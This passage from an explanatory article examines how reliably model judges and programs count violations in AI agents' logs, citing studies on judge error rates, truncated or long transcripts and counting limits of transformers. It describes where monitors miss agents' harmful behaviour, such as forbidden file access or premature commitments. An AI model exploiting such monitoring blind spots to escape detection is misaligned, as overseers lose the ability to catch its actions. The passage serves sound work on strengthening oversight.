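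The corrected total is only an estimate. Even with known error rates, the number of flags varies by chance, which typically moves the result by about five entries. In practice, someone also has to estimate the rates by checking the model's judgements on a sample. Suppose a person checks 200 entries without violations, on which the model raises two false alarms on average. If it raises only one, the formula gives 50 violations, and if it raises three, about 30.

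The correction also does not show which flags are wrong. A person who reviews all 58 flagged entries will find 38 violations. The other two are among the 1,942 entries the model did not flag, and reading 200 of those at random gives only about a 20 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying the same judge's error rates to different models can bias a comparison between them, sometimes enough to make the worse model look better. For example, if one agent's violations are harder to recognize, the judge will miss more of them, and a correction based on another agent's log will not account for the additional misses.

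A program also cannot count actions missing from the log or determine what counts as one violation. If an agent tries to open the same forbidden file three times, someone has to decide whether that is one violation or three.

### Model judges on long transcripts

The example assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same throughout the log. But studies of model judges suggest that the rates depend on the transcript's length, how software presents it, and the kind of error the judge has to find.

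*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find errors in records of agents at work and name each error's type. It contains 148 records, in which people marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11 percent for getting both the place and the type right.

Judging the steps one at a time works much better. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.4 as a judge of whole records with GPT-5.4 in a system that assesses individual steps of the same records. With the step-by-step system, the share of flagged steps that people had also marked as errors rose from 29 to 82 percent for research tasks and from 7 to 86 percent for longer coding tasks. About 29 percent of all steps in the benchmark contain an error, so the whole-record judge did no better than picking steps at random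 would on average. Its 7 percent on coding tasks is so low that it may often have cited the wrong step even when it had noticed a real error.

However, this measure is incomplete for counting because it does not show how many errors the judge missed. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and they acknowledge that the benchmark's annotators were inconsistent about which step to mark.

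Some errors also show up only across several steps. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People reviewed 100 of its conversations and confirmed 23 defects, such as confusion about what was in the cart or whether the customer had confirmed the order, but the automatic quality check had not failed any conversation.

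However, the judge model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. Its scoring form had only three categories, intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these scores, only technical failures and a few fixed rules. The count of zero therefore came from the design of the software around the judge. The correction formula cannot help here either, because it needs flags and there were none.

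A judge may also never see the part of a transcript that matters. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), model judges of customer-service conversations passed all 11 cases in which people had confirmed that the agent committed to an action too early. The software removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters before the judge read it, and an agent's log can easily be longer than that.

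Longer transcripts are harder even when the judge can see everything. *StepShield* (2026) tested how often a model judge detected an agent's harmful behaviour early enough for intervention. The rate was 71 percent for runs of 3 to 8 steps and 47 percent for runs of 15 to 20. The judge did best when it saw the current step and the previous five, and slightly worse when it saw all the earlier steps. Some judges lose far more accuracy than others on long transcripts. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven models were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. Error rates from short transcripts are therefore not a sound basis for correcting a count from a long one.

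### Whether larger models will still need tools

Models will probably get better at exact counting. The median model of 2026 counts about twice as many identical items as the median model of 2024. GPT-5 can decide parity for 128 bits with written reasoning, but not in a single pass. Models can also write a counting program when they identify a task that needs one, and developers are now training them to split up long documents.

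Changes in architecture could help too. Standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the input length. To reduce this computation, many current models combine attention with recurrent layers, which update a fixed-size state at each token. According to the sources Sandlund cites, Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers and 24 full-attention layers, and Qwen3.5 uses three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

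Recurrent layers update a state, as a running tally requires, but they have not yet solved the counting problem. In Dai and Fan's tests, Kimi K3 lost count of identical items at about 54, well before several other leading models did. In Chang and Bisk's experiments, newer recurrent designs counted less reliably than older ones. Developers chose recurrent layers mainly to reduce the computation needed for long inputs, and training may never teach them to keep an exact tally.

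The theoretical limits on transformers are weak evidence that future models will fail on logs of realistic length. Yuan and colleagues argue that transformers face structural barriers to exact computation, including limited depth and difficulty with functions that change abruptly. A larger model still has a fixed number of layers and finite numerical precision. But counting lies within TC0, and a network can spread a large count over several numbers.

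Failures of learning are a more serious concern, because they persist even where weights that would count correctly exist. Bigger models do not reliably learn to count further, and Claude Opus got worse at counting while it improved at abstract puzzles. The failures are also abrupt, and a wrong total looks just like a right one, so an overseer who has seen a model count correctly many times may get no warning when a log becomes slightly too long for the model to count.

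Reliability is the strongest argument for using a tool. If errors are independent, a model that tallies 2,000 entries in writing must average no more than about one mistake per 200,000 steps to get the total right 99 percent of the time. A future model might manage that, but it would still write thousands of tokens to do what a few lines of code do exactly and with very little computation. Tools will probably remain better for counting entries in long logs, comparing long lists, replaying many switches and adding up ledgers. For short lists and rubrics, a model that shows its steps is often good enough already.

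Scale should help more with judging the individual entries, which a program cannot do. In the log of 2,000 entries, a better model that wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless entries would lower the average total from 58 to 40. That total would match the true count only because about two false flags would offset two missed violations.

### Impossibility results as design specifications

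*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, proposes 16 specifications that turn theoretical limits into rules for engineers. Each consists of a computable boundary, the consequence of crossing it, and a design rule. The main boundary is the number of reasoning steps a transformer can take before its accuracy collapses. Guo derives this limit from the number of layers and the embedding dimension, and reports values between 19 and 31 steps for 12 architectures. According to the thesis, training cannot move the limit, and fine-tuning on ideal solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

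This would let an overseer calculate in advance when to hand a task to a tool, but the number does not fit what deployed models can do. In Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 was still reliable after 320 additions and subtractions. These may not be steps in Guo's sense, but they resemble the work in an audit. Training can also matter far more than the thesis suggests. Bai and colleagues got a small network to learn multiplication by adding a training target, without changing its architecture.

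An overseer also cannot use a limit that depends only on architecture to predict where a particular model will fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost count much earlier when a list used section signs instead of commas, although the model's layers and dimensions were the same.

Many proven limits on counting take effect only at enormous lengths. Under moderate assumptions about a large model, the bound that Yehudai and colleagues proved for deep networks guarantees an error only beyond three trillion tokens. An engineer can use such a theorem to explain why a method eventually breaks down, but not to determine whether 500 entries are too many.

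Guo's format works better with measured limits. A team could test its model on logs with known totals, in the format its agents produce, to find the length at which the model starts to make mistakes. The specification would then set a boundary well below that length and send anything longer to a program. The team would have to repeat the test for every new version, since Claude Opus lost more than four fifths of its counting capacity between versions 4.6 and 4.8.

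For tasks that require judgement, the boundary should be an error rate instead of a length. To average less than one false alarm in the log of 2,000 entries, a judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,960 harmless entries. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of human checking, because even a judge that raised no false alarms on 5,000 harmless entries could have a true rate as high as about one in 1,700.
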